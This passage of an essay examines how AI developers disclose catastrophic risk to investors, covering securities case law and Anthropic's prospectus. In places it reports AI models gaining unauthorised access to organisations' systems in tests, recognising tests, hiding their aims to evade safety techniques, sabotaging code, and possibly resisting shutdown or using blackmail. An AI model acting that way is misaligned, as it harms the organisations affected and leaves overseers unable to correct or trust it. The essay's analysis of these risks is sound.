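Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The accident combined a small leak with human error, and the study had found that these contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. One accident could not show whether the study's overall figure was right, but this finding, which the NRC had kept, would have been the more useful warning.

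AI developers have weaker evidence for estimating risk than Rasmussen's team had. Valves of the same design fail at fairly stable rates, and engineers can test thousands of them. A new AI model can behave differently from its predecessor, and may also behave differently when it detects a test. The executive summary and a one-word risk rating are more alike, because both can reach many more people than the uncertainties behind them.

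### What a company can check instead

A company can examine the parts of an estimate even when nobody can verify the total. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for scrutiny of the pathways to a catastrophe and of the assumptions and mathematics behind the odds.

The AI developer's advisers disagree mainly about its safeguards, so it could hire skilled attackers to try to get past them. Suppose 2% of their attempts succeed. For a single attempt, this seems to support the product team. But if criminals made 200 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 98%, which is very close to the outside expert's figure. The product team may have estimated the chance per attempt and the expert the chance per year. The managers would then need evidence about how many attempts criminals make and how quickly the developer blocks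 their accounts, both of which the developer can measure.

Forecasts of intermediate steps are also worth checking, because they come true or fail within a few years. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave about a 9% chance, and superforecasters about 2%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for progress at Anthropic was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, though this included progress from all causes, and METR attributed most of the increase, but not all of it, to AI. These misses are a reason to distrust estimates of danger that depend on slow progress, but they are much weaker evidence about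 whether highly capable AI would be dangerous.

Some of an estimate's assumptions are matters of fact, such as whether the safeguards it counts on are switched on. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons, but The Next Web reported that they did not cover 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The filters' failure rate in tests would have been the wrong number to use in a risk estimate for those chats, because the filters could not block anything in them.

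Near misses supply some of the missing record. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, much as operators at Three Mile Island did eighteen months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other operators, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

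A count of near misses can be too low if the search for them was incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered in August, while preparing material for METR, that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

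The wider search is reassuring, but it relied on one of Anthropic's models to recognise misconduct by others. A developer that cites a search that found no misconduct as evidence of low risk could test the search by planting transcripts of known incidents among those being searched and counting how many the search finds.

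## Stating an estimate that is disputed or cannot be checked

An AI developer may have to publish its prospectus while its advisers still disagree about whether the chance of an attack is 0.1%, 1% or 10% a year. It can be liable for what it writes about that chance even though nobody can show which adviser is right. Courts mostly ask whether the managers believed what they wrote and had the grounds a reader would expect.

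### Suing over a prospectus

Section 11 is unusually favourable to investors. A buyer who shows a material falsehood or omission in the registration statement doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. People who bought their shares later on the market can also sue, as long as the company sold those shares under that registration statement. Buyers have to prove that they relied on the document only if they bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least a year from the registration's effective date. Even then, they can do so without showing that they read it. Buyers who already knew about the falsehood or omission can't recover, but the defendants have to prove that they knew.

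Besides the directors and signatories, buyers can sue the company itself, anyone who agreed to be named in the document as a future director, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Accountants, engineers and similar professionals are liable only for the parts they agreed to put their names to.

Everyone except the company has a "due diligence" defence. They must prove that they investigated reasonably and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true and complete. The standard is the care that a prudent person would take with their own property. On catastrophic risk, a prudent director would at least read the company's risk report and ask which of the safety staff disagree with it, since only asking the chief executive whether the models are safe would hardly meet the standard.

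Directors can more easily defend a passage that rests on an outside expert's authority, as audited accounts do. They need only show that they did not believe it was untrue and had no reasonable grounds to. A developer could try to use this rule by printing an outside evaluator's risk assessment in its prospectus, but the evaluator would have to consent and would then probably be liable for the passage. A small nonprofit would be unwise to accept that liability for an estimate that nobody can check.

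The law also limits damages. A buyer who still holds the shares can recover at most the price they paid, capped at the offering price, minus what the shares are worth when they sue. Suppose Anthropic's shares, which cost $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50, had fallen to $60 by then. Someone who paid $111.50 would have lost $51.50 a share but could claim only $23, the same as someone who paid $83. Defendants can reduce damages further by proving that part of the fall had another cause, such as a general drop in technology shares. In early December, Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offering price, so holders who sued then could have recovered nothing under Section 11 for anything the prospectus had left out.

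Investors must bring a Section 11 suit within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and no more than three years after the offering. A prospectus from November 2026 can describe a danger over the next ten years, but a catastrophe in 2031 would come too late for such a suit. Investors are more likely to sue over something that comes out sooner, such as a leaked estimate or a failed safety test.

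Rule 10b-5 doesn't cap damages at the offering price, but it requires intent or recklessness, which is much worse than an honest mistake. Investors must describe specific evidence of that intent or recklessness at the start of the case. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) explains that a court lets the case continue only if the guilty explanation is at least as convincing as any innocent one. If the developer's managers were honest but careless about the security team's evidence, investors might win under Section 11 but lose under Rule 10b-5.

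### A probability as an opinion

The developer's statement "we believe the chance of an attack is about 1% a year" is an opinion. Courts would probably judge it by the rules in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), although that case was about legal compliance, not probabilities.

Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its arrangements with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from the manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares then sued under Section 11. They expressly did not allege fraud, but argued that the statement was untrue because Omnicare had been breaking the law.

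The Court rejected that argument. Someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" has admitted that they could be mistaken, unlike someone who says "the coffee is hot." A sincere opinion is therefore not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. If criminals carried out the attack a month after the offering, that alone would not make the developer liable for its 1% estimate. It would not even show that the estimate was wrong, because things with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

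A company can still be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. If the managers privately accept the outside expert's 10% and print 1%, they have misstated their own belief. In a footnote, however, the Court wrote that a company would not be liable for an opinion it disbelieved if the opinion happened to be correct. The developer's lawyers might therefore argue that investors could not win even with an email in which the managers accepted 10%, because nobody can prove that 1% was incorrect. Investors could reply that 1% was wrong on the evidence the company had, or that the company misled them by leaving out what it knew. Their reply is untested, but it seems stronger to me because the lawyers' argument would let companies lie most freely about the dangers that are hardest to check.

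A company can also be liable for a false fact inside an opinion. For example, "We believe the chance is about 1% because our safeguards stopped every attack in testing" includes a factual claim about the tests. If one attack got through, the company can be liable even if its managers sincerely believed the 1% estimate.

The most important rule for disputed estimates is that a company can mislead investors by leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion. The Court imagined a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. Investors expect an opinion that is sincere and that “fairly aligns with the information in the issuer’s possession at the time”. The developer's 1% estimate would fail that test if the security team had since withdrawn it.

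Companies don't have to disclose every fact that weighs against an opinion they state. In the Court's example, a single junior lawyer doubts that a practice is legal, while six senior colleagues approve it. The company can leave out the junior lawyer's doubts, even if they later prove correct, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence.

A reasonable person would expect a more detailed investigation behind a precise opinion than a vague one. The Court compared an executive who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse with one who believes there are enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, a developer that prints "0.8% a year" implies that it did more work than one that prints "low", and the figure could mislead if it came from a show of hands. Averaging the three advisers' estimates wouldn't help much either, because none of them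 believes the resulting 3.7%.

Companies can protect themselves by explaining what an opinion is based on or by making clear how tentative it is. Justice Scalia, who joined only part of the Court's reasoning, thought that words like "I believe" already showed that an opinion was tentative, and asked whether companies would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation". He also argued that anyone who relies on an expert relies on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough. That is reasonable for lawyers, who have a fairly settled idea of what checking a contract involves, but much less persuasive for AI catastrophes, where there is no agreed method. Managers might consider a year of testing sufficient, or an afternoon's discussion, and readers can't tell which took place unless the company explains.

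### When a senior researcher disagrees

Suppose the developer writes in its prospectus that it believes the safeguards on its models are adequate. A month earlier, its head of safety research said publicly that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. The prospectus doesn't mention this. Regulators who share the researcher's fears later restrict the developer's models, the shares fall below the offering price, and investors sue. The researcher's estimate is like the one Evan Hubinger gave before Anthropic's offering, but the prospectus sentence and the lawsuit are invented.

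The investors would point out that the head of safety research is not comparable to the junior lawyer in the Court's example, and probably knows more about the safeguards than any director. In Omnicare, one of the company's lawyers had allegedly warned that a particular contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Court sent the case back and told the lower court to consider that lawyer's status and expertise. Investors who read that a company believes its safeguards are adequate would naturally assume that the person in charge of studying them agrees.

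The company would answer that the researcher's 10% estimate covers every developer's AI for a decade, including models that nobody has built, while the sentence in the prospectus is about models already on sale. It would add that the estimate was public, so investors already had it. It would also point out that the Court requires judges to read an opinion together with the warnings around it and in light of the industry's customs, and that AI researchers' disagreement about extinction is well known.

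On these facts, I think the company should win, mainly because the two statements are about different questions. Its argument about publicity is weaker, because investors can't tell from a figure in a newspaper whether the researcher's reasons include anything about the company's own models.

The result would be different if the researcher had written to the board that attackers got past the current model's safeguards in a fifth of tests. The company would then have had information that directly contradicted its opinion, and leaving it out would be hard to defend even if most staff were satisfied.

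An employee's rank matters mostly as a sign of what they know. Investors learn little from a sales director's fear of extinction, but a junior engineer who ran the failed tests could be an important source. The chief executive is a special case because they sign the registration statement. If they give a high estimate, investors can question whether the company believes its own reassurances. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is too broad to contradict a statement about current safeguards, but it would be awkward beside a claim that an AI catastrophe is a remote possibility.

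The number of people who agree with the researcher also matters, but it is less informative for probabilities than for the yes-or-no question facing the lawyers in the Court's example. Suppose six of the developer's experts put the annual chance of the attack at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. If each expert gets equal weight, the average is about 1.5%, fifteen times the majority's figure. With a $300 billion loss, the expected annual loss rises from $300 million to about $4.5 billion. The Court's example still gives the company a good argument for leaving out a lone outlier, but the argument is weaker when that one estimate raises the average so much.

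Finally, if the managers asked for the researcher's reasons, considered them and recorded why they were not convinced, investors will struggle to show that the company's opinion lacked a proper basis. This will be much easier to show if the managers never replied to the researcher.

Investors have to identify the particular facts that the company left out, which the U.S. Supreme Court called “no small task”. They usually can't see internal memos before they sue, so they depend on leaks and public statements. A developer may therefore be easier to sue if its researchers speak freely about the danger than if they keep quiet, even though speaking freely leaves its investors better informed.

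### Evidence that falls short of proof

Incidents and test results are firmer evidence than a researcher's overall estimate, but they may still be too few to prove anything. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to treat reports of side effects as immaterial just because they were not statistically significant.

Matrixx's most important product was a cold remedy called Zicam. According to Gibson Dunn, the investors alleged that three medical experts had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Nine people had sued over the same problem, and two researchers had presented findings about a link at a national medical conference. Matrixx disclosed none of this. It forecast revenue growth of 50%, and later forecast 80%. When the press reported an official investigation, it called the claims about Zicam “completely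 unfounded and misleading”. After a television programme covered the story in February 2004, the shares fell 23.8% in a day.

The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators often act before the statistics settle a question, partly because some harms are too rare or subtle to produce enough data. Investors can reasonably do the same. But a company doesn't have to disclose every complaint. Reichertz's *A MATRIXX Revolution, Part II* quotes the Court's observation that the US drug regulator recorded nearly 500,000 reports of adverse events in 2009, and that a patient who falls ill after taking a drug has not necessarily fallen ill because of it. There has to be something more than the existence of reports, and it can come from their “source, content, and context.”

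AI developers also receive far more reports than investors could use. Anthropic's search for past incidents initially flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A report is more likely to be material if a skilled evaluator made it, it shows a model getting past a safeguard the company relies on, and the model brings in much of the company's revenue. A single break-in to a replica of a bank's network could meet all three conditions, although one test provides very little evidence of how often the safeguard fails.

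Matrixx is weaker support for disclosing the head of safety research's estimate. Cozen O'Connor's *Supreme Court noses the door open a bit wider for plaintiffs* notes that the Court did not see the evidence as a handful of anecdotes, because medical professionals had reported on actual patients. An estimate of the chance of extinction is a judgement about something that has never happened. If the researcher based it partly on observations of the company's own models, Matrixx supports disclosing those observations more than the 10% itself.

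The case is most useful as a warning against overconfident denials. Matrixx called claims that Zicam could cause a loss of smell "completely unfounded", but experts it later convened found too little evidence to decide either way. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it dismissed a danger as baseless when its own tests were inconclusive. The Court also thought the investors had described facts suggesting that Matrixx kept quiet because it knew how the market would react. However, the Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed their allegations were true.

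### Protection for forecasts and vague optimism

In 1995, Congress gave companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, investors can't recover in a private lawsuit over a forecast if the company identified it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. Even without the warnings, investors generally have to prove that an executive who made or approved the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading, which is much harder than proving a claim under Section 11.

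The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already file public reports. It therefore didn't protect Anthropic's prospectus, although it can protect forecasts in the company's later reports. The SEC can extend it. Mondaq's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) reports that the agency has asked for comments on modernising the IPO process. Corso's *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos* (2026) describes a separate suggestion by the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to protect listed companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affect their businesses. That could matter to AI developers, whose incidents often make headlines, but neither the consultation nor Atkins's suggestion was a rule.

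Even after a company has listed, an estimate of catastrophic risk may fall outside the safe harbour. Its definition covers forecasts of revenue and other financial items, management's plans, future economic performance and the assumptions behind these. "An attack would cost us $300 billion" probably qualifies. "AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity" doesn't clearly fit unless the company uses it as an assumption in a financial forecast. "Our safeguards are adequate" probably doesn't qualify, because it describes the present.

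In an IPO, a company can instead turn to the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings alongside a forecast can stop it from misleading a reasonable investor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) explains that standards vary among the federal appeals courts, but warnings that satisfy the statutory safe harbour will almost certainly be good enough here. The doctrine covers predictions, not facts the company already knows. Suppose the developer writes that it expects its safeguards to stop large attacks but that a determined attacker could get past them. The warning protects that prediction, but it does little for the company if it left out a test from last month in which an attacker got past the safeguards.

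The law protects vague optimism, or puffery, because it is too empty for a reasonable investor to rely on. In Omnicare, the Court contrasted puffery with a "determinate, verifiable statement" about a television's resolution. Almost anyone would call "We care deeply about safety" puffery, while "we test every model before release" is a factual claim. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in a draft prospectus that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. It also said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, so an investor could hardly treat that belief as a promise of profit.

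"Adequate safeguards" falls between these examples. Nobody can measure adequacy exactly, but people can check whether the safeguards failed in tests. A developer that attracts customers by claiming to be safer than its rivals would also struggle to argue that investors ignore what it writes about safety.

### Choosing the words

These are some ways in which the developer could describe the attack, assuming that its managers believe what they write:

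| Wording | Main legal weakness | What an investor learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is central to our work." | Almost none, because it is puffery | Nothing about the danger |
| "Criminals could use our models for a large attack." | Misleading if the company knows they already have | The danger exists, but its probability could be one in ten or one in a million |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate." | Implies that the company has tested them and that its evidence broadly supports the conclusion | The managers' conclusion, but not their reasons |
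| "We estimate the chance at 1% a year." | Implies careful analysis and hides a hundredfold disagreement | A number, with no way to judge it |
| "Our advisers' estimates range from 0.1% to 10% a year, mainly because they disagree about how well our safeguards would work. We cannot verify any of these figures." | The description of the advisers and their reasons has to be accurate | How large the disagreement is and what causes it |

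The vaguest wording is the safest, as long as the company also describes the material risks the SEC requires in a prospectus. But saying more doesn't always increase legal risk. The range is probably safer than the bare 1% or the claim about adequate safeguards, because it includes the basis for the estimates and is presented as tentative. Omnicare requires only one of these.

Legal safety and usefulness to the reader conflict most when a developer chooses between the range and the plain warning that criminals could use the models. A lawyer who only wanted to avoid lawsuits would choose the warning, because it contains fewer facts that could turn out to be wrong and no numbers to compare with internal emails. An investor would learn much more from the range. If the developer has kept a dated record of each estimate and the reasons for it, the legal risk added by giving the range seems small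 to me, though the effect on customers and the share price might not be.

The developer could disclose the view of its head of safety research similarly. It could write that some of its senior researchers put the chance of human extinction from any company's AI within ten years above 10%, that others put it far lower, and that nobody can check either view. Investors could then hardly claim that the developer had hidden the disagreement. The developer would still have to separately disclose any failed tests of its own safeguards.

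## Writing the warning, with Anthropic's prospectus as the main case

Anthropic had to describe dangers like these in the 93 pages of risk factors in its October 2026 filing. Most press accounts quote the same 61-word sentence on existential risk, and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed it in full. In that sentence, Anthropic writes that concerns “have been raised both within our organization” and by outside researchers, regulators and others. The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse it or let it act largely on its own.

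This statement is only about concerns, so it would be true even if just two junior employees had once worried about extinction. In fact, the people at Anthropic who have raised the concern include its chief executive and the head of its alignment science team, Evan Hubinger. In September Hubinger said, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Investors who read only the prospectus would not learn how senior he is or how strongly he believes this. The prospectus wording is also safer legally, because Anthropic gives no opinion of its own about the danger, so investors would struggle to show that its managers privately hold a different one.

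The condition about safeguards softens the warning further, because a reader could take it to mean that only careless developers are dangerous. But elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic admits that its own safeguards are incomplete and have not always worked. It also says that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Readers have to find these passages and put them together to get a more serious warning than the famous sentence gives.

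### Self-preservation, tests and automated research

Anthropic warns that models could "resist shutdown", conceal information and behave in ways resembling blackmail to protect themselves. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company presents this as a concern about more advanced future systems and does not claim that Claude behaves this way now. But Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that Anthropic's research had already found models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information in controlled tests. "Could" may be fair for ordinary use, but investors would learn more from a sentence about what the models had already done.

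Anthropic is franker about how little its tests can prove. It warns that models may recognise a test, and that they sometimes develop unexpected abilities during training, which staff may not notice until after release. Nolan reports that it also says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned “may decline as a result”. Companies rarely tell investors that they may come to understand a risk less well over time. If Anthropic is right, a rating of "low" in 2028 could be less reliable than the same rating today.

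The company also relies on its models to write much of its code and to do a growing share of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to catch it. It could also pass flaws on to its successors, and Anthropic warns that these flaws would be “difficult to detect or remediate” (quoted by CBS News). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If he is right, shareholders are exposed whether the plan fails or succeeds.

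On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add a sentence on this subject. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company wrote that it “may imminently meet” its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when Anthropic will slow development or strengthen safeguards. For an investor, this may be the most useful sentence on catastrophic risk in the document, because it could turn out to be wrong. It refers to a defined threshold and implies that Anthropic could cross it soon, so readers of the first annual report can check whether it did.

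The reason for the addition isn't public. Anthropic submitted a first confidential draft on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. Analysts sometimes compare such versions to guess what SEC staff asked about. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* does this, but warns that a change can also reflect new developments in the business or the managers' own choice. The SEC's letters, due from mid-December, may reveal the reason.

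Press quotations from the prospectus are worth checking against the final wording, because most come from the October version or from the draft that circulated in September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration took effect, begins the risk factors on page 30 instead of page 26, so the company was still changing the document.

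### Figures for contracts but not for catastrophes

None of these press accounts includes a probability of catastrophe or an estimate of its cost, and neither do Mowshowitz's ten main points from a close reading. Anthropic almost certainly didn't give a percentage for human extinction, because reporters would have been very unlikely to leave one out. Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate appears in the coverage only as something he has said elsewhere.

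Anthropic does give figures for ordinary risks. Its five largest customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and it has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing. National Law Review reports that the company also estimated a further $150 billion to $175 billion in potential payments under arrangements with no fixed amount. So it is willing to publish a range for an uncertain sum, although contract payments are much easier to estimate than disasters.

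Anthropic could easily have supplied some of the missing figures. In the September draft, it called its safety work “resource-intensive” but gave no amount. According to Hindustan Times, the company said that same month that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, but an investor who has just read that the safeguards are incomplete would want to know roughly how much the company spends on improving them.

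An insurance premium could have given investors an outside estimate of the risk, one of the few that somebody would have backed with their own capital. An insurer that charged $1 billion a year for $100 billion of cover would presumably think the chance of paying out in full was below 1% a year. But Anthropic warns that insurers may lack the expertise and the money to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and without a premium, investors lose that estimate.

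### One warning taken apart

In a passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presents a danger to the public as a danger to shareholders. The company warns that increasingly autonomous systems could “take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention.” It adds that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, even if its own models were not responsible, could damage the industry's reputation and provoke a public backlash and “sweeping regulatory responses” that would hurt Anthropic's business.

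The trigger is an AI system that acts on its own, without anyone misusing it, because its aims differ from what people intended, someone specified its objective badly, or it is trying to preserve itself. Any developer could have built the system, so a buyer who chose Anthropic for its safety work is still exposed to other developers' carelessness.

In this passage, Anthropic mentions injury only to the AI industry and itself, without identifying the victims that the word "harmful" implies. It lists bodily injury, property damage and the release of hazardous substances elsewhere, when it discusses who pays for damage done by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The prospectus seems to mention victims mainly where they could sue.

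Public anger and regulation cause the business loss, so it can happen even if nobody proves which model did the damage. This is plausible because US government restrictions led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline in June, even though nobody had been hurt.

The passage leaves out how likely such an incident is, how soon it might happen, and what "sweeping" rules would do to sales. Anthropic could have illustrated the effect on sales without estimating any probability. If governments suspended all advanced AI models for three months, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate. The Tech Portal reports that it also has $69.8 billion of purchase and lease payments due within twelve months, or about $17 billion a quarter. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to make those payments for more than seven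 quarters if it had no income, no other costs and no increase in the payments. Under these generous assumptions, it could survive a three-month suspension fairly comfortably, but a permanent ban would eventually ruin it, and the phrase "could adversely affect our business" covers both outcomes.

### Three ways to write it

The drafts below are invented for comparison, although the last one uses real published estimates. The first is generic:

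> AI systems could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Such harm, or the fear of it, could damage our reputation, lead to new regulation and adversely affect our business.

Nothing in this draft could turn out to be false, and almost any company that uses AI could publish it. EU rules would probably forbid it for that reason. A reader learns only that the company or its lawyers have thought of the risk.

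The second is specific but has no number:

> Our models increasingly act without a person approving each step. A model with aims we did not intend could disable hospital computers or help someone make a biological weapon, and many people could die. Our tests might not reveal the danger, because models sometimes recognise that we are testing them. Another developer's model could do the same harm. Governments might then suspend all advanced models, including ours. We would lose sales while still owing payments for computing, and our insurance might not cover the claims.

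Readers of this draft can trace how a danger from the model would affect the share price, and question each step. They could ask how long the company could keep paying for computing during a suspension, or how often its models detect that they are being tested. The draft also mentions the people who would die, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of this is.

The third version keeps that text and adds an estimate and its basis:

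> People inside and outside our company disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Our chief executive's public estimates of the chance that AI goes very badly wrong range from 10% to 25%, with no time limit. The head of our alignment science team puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, but considers the risk from current models low. Both are personal judgements about AI from all developers. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Nobody can verify these estimates. In our August risk report, we rated the risk from misalignment in our own models as low. If governments suspended our models for three months, we would lose about $17 billion of revenue at our third-quarter rate, and we would still owe computing payments of a similar size.

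Amodei's 25% estimate covered destabilised societies and severe misuse as well as extinction, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, so calling it the chance of extinction would misstate it. Quoting Hubinger's 10% without his caveat about current models would make today's products sound far more dangerous than he thinks they are.

This version lets a reader distinguish the long-run danger of AI in general from the danger of the models Anthropic sells now. It also shows that the estimates differ very widely and that the high ones come from senior people at the company. The estimates still don't combine into a single probability for Anthropic's shares, and the draft shouldn't imply that they do.

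A company that wanted to look safe could print the tournament's 0.38% and leave out its own staff's estimates without saying anything false. Including both the staff's estimates and the best-known lower ones makes that kind of selection harder.

People may also quote the number without its explanation, as happened with the summary of the 1975 reactor study. A newspaper could report "Anthropic: 25% chance of catastrophe" and ignore the rest. The company can't prevent this, but it can state the scope of each estimate in the same sentence as the figure, so that anyone quoting the figure alone has to cut the sentence. Length doesn't justify leaving the estimates out, since they would add only about 0.2% to a 70,000-word section.

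### What other companies write

SpaceX spent 38 pages of its prospectus on risks, or 14% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Those pages also had to cover rockets and satellites as well as xAI, which suggests that SpaceX's investors read much less about AI. Page counts can't show whether its AI warnings were more specific than Anthropic's.

A Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times found that few companies, if any, had previously suggested that their own product could lead to human extinction. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all develop advanced AI, but the AI risks they described in their annual reports for 2024 were mainly inaccurate or offensive output, biased results, legal claims and regulation. Part of the difference from Anthropic's prospectus is reasonable, because if governments suspended AI models for three months, Alphabet would still have its search advertising, while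 Anthropic would have almost nothing to sell.

That explanation doesn't work for extinction, which would end the search business too. People outside Anthropic also share the concern. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Alphabet could truthfully have written that people within its organisation had raised such concerns.

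Most large American companies now mention AI among their risks, but their worries are more modest. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) cites research by The Conference Board and Harvard Law School, which found that 72% of S&P 500 companies flagged AI as a risk in their annual reports, up from 12% two years earlier. The most common worry was reputation, which 38% cited. Forty-five companies warned that AI projects might not deliver what they had promised, 42 cited AI that deals directly with customers, and 24 cited privacy.

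Cybersecurity came up in 20% of the reports. Forty companies warned that AI would make attacks on them faster or more sophisticated. Eighteen warned that they depended on outside suppliers of cloud and AI services, whose failures their own precautions could not prevent. These 18 companies described a risk close to the one in Anthropic's own warning, but as customers. If a government shut down Claude, a company that had built its customer service on Claude would face a supplier failure, and its investors might never have read about existential risk.

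### Candour, marketing or legal caution

Reviewers disagreed about how candid Anthropic had been. The New York Times' *A Human Reads the Anthropic I.P.O. Filing* (2026) called Anthropic's willingness to discuss existential risk in the prospectus unparalleled, though it asked whether honesty is comforting. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly and “only in the passive voice”, treated most alignment problems as routine, and considerably played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic was more open than other companies are with their investors but less open than its own leaders are in interviews.

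Others suspect that the warnings are a sales technique, since a product powerful enough to end civilisation must also be worth a lot of money. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley accused Amodei of exaggerating the risks to boost Anthropic's reputation and business. He replied that his concerns were genuine, that people could already check some of his claims, and others would depend on the future. Anthropic benefits commercially from looking responsible. Boston 25 News reports that it courts business customers by emphasising safety, and the founders' letter in the prospectus says the company was founded in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

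The warnings could be sincere even if they benefit Anthropic commercially, because an honest company with the same beliefs would also advertise its safety work. Amodei was already estimating the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023, long before Anthropic had public shares to sell. If the prospectus were mainly meant to advertise how dangerously powerful the technology is, it would probably also give the danger more prominence than a sentence attributing concerns to unnamed people.

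Still, critics who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger and those who think it understates it could both be partly right. A large, vague danger can make a technology sound impressive. Failed tests, estimates from senior staff and the cost of a suspension are much less flattering, but investors would need those details to judge the risk.

Ordinary legal caution could explain the vagueness at least as well as marketing does. National Law Review describes the drafting of risk factors in general as “inherently defensive” and notes that companies often copy themes from their peers' filings, so it cautions against treating these disclosures as a guide to what companies consider most important. Whatever Anthropic's managers believed, a careful lawyer would have wanted the prospectus to warn about extinction without committing the company to a view. We can't tell from the wording alone whether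 legal caution or marketing mattered more.

The warning could also weaken over time if other companies copy it. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) treats the filing as preparation for other AI listings. If OpenAI's lawyers reuse Anthropic's sentence, investors will learn little from it about OpenAI.

Anthropic told investors that it took a “different approach from that of a typical company” to AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money to compete in building AI that acts more independently, even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up.

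Investors would want to know how far Anthropic would slow down to prevent that, because delay is expensive. Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would not slow down on its own, and he thought the filing played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that reading is right, people who bought shares in the offering had already paid when they got a firmer promise, in the listing-day message that Hindustan Times quoted.

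## Correcting the warning after an incident

Suppose an AI developer warns in its prospectus that its models "could" break into other organisations' computers, and six months later one of them does. The warning is still literally true, because it could happen again, but most readers would take "could" to mean that it hasn't happened yet. Investors have repeatedly sued companies over that implication. Two of the most important cases involved Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta), which both develop advanced AI today.

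### The Google+ bug

The earlier of the two decisions is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from the western states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it took the investors' allegations as true.

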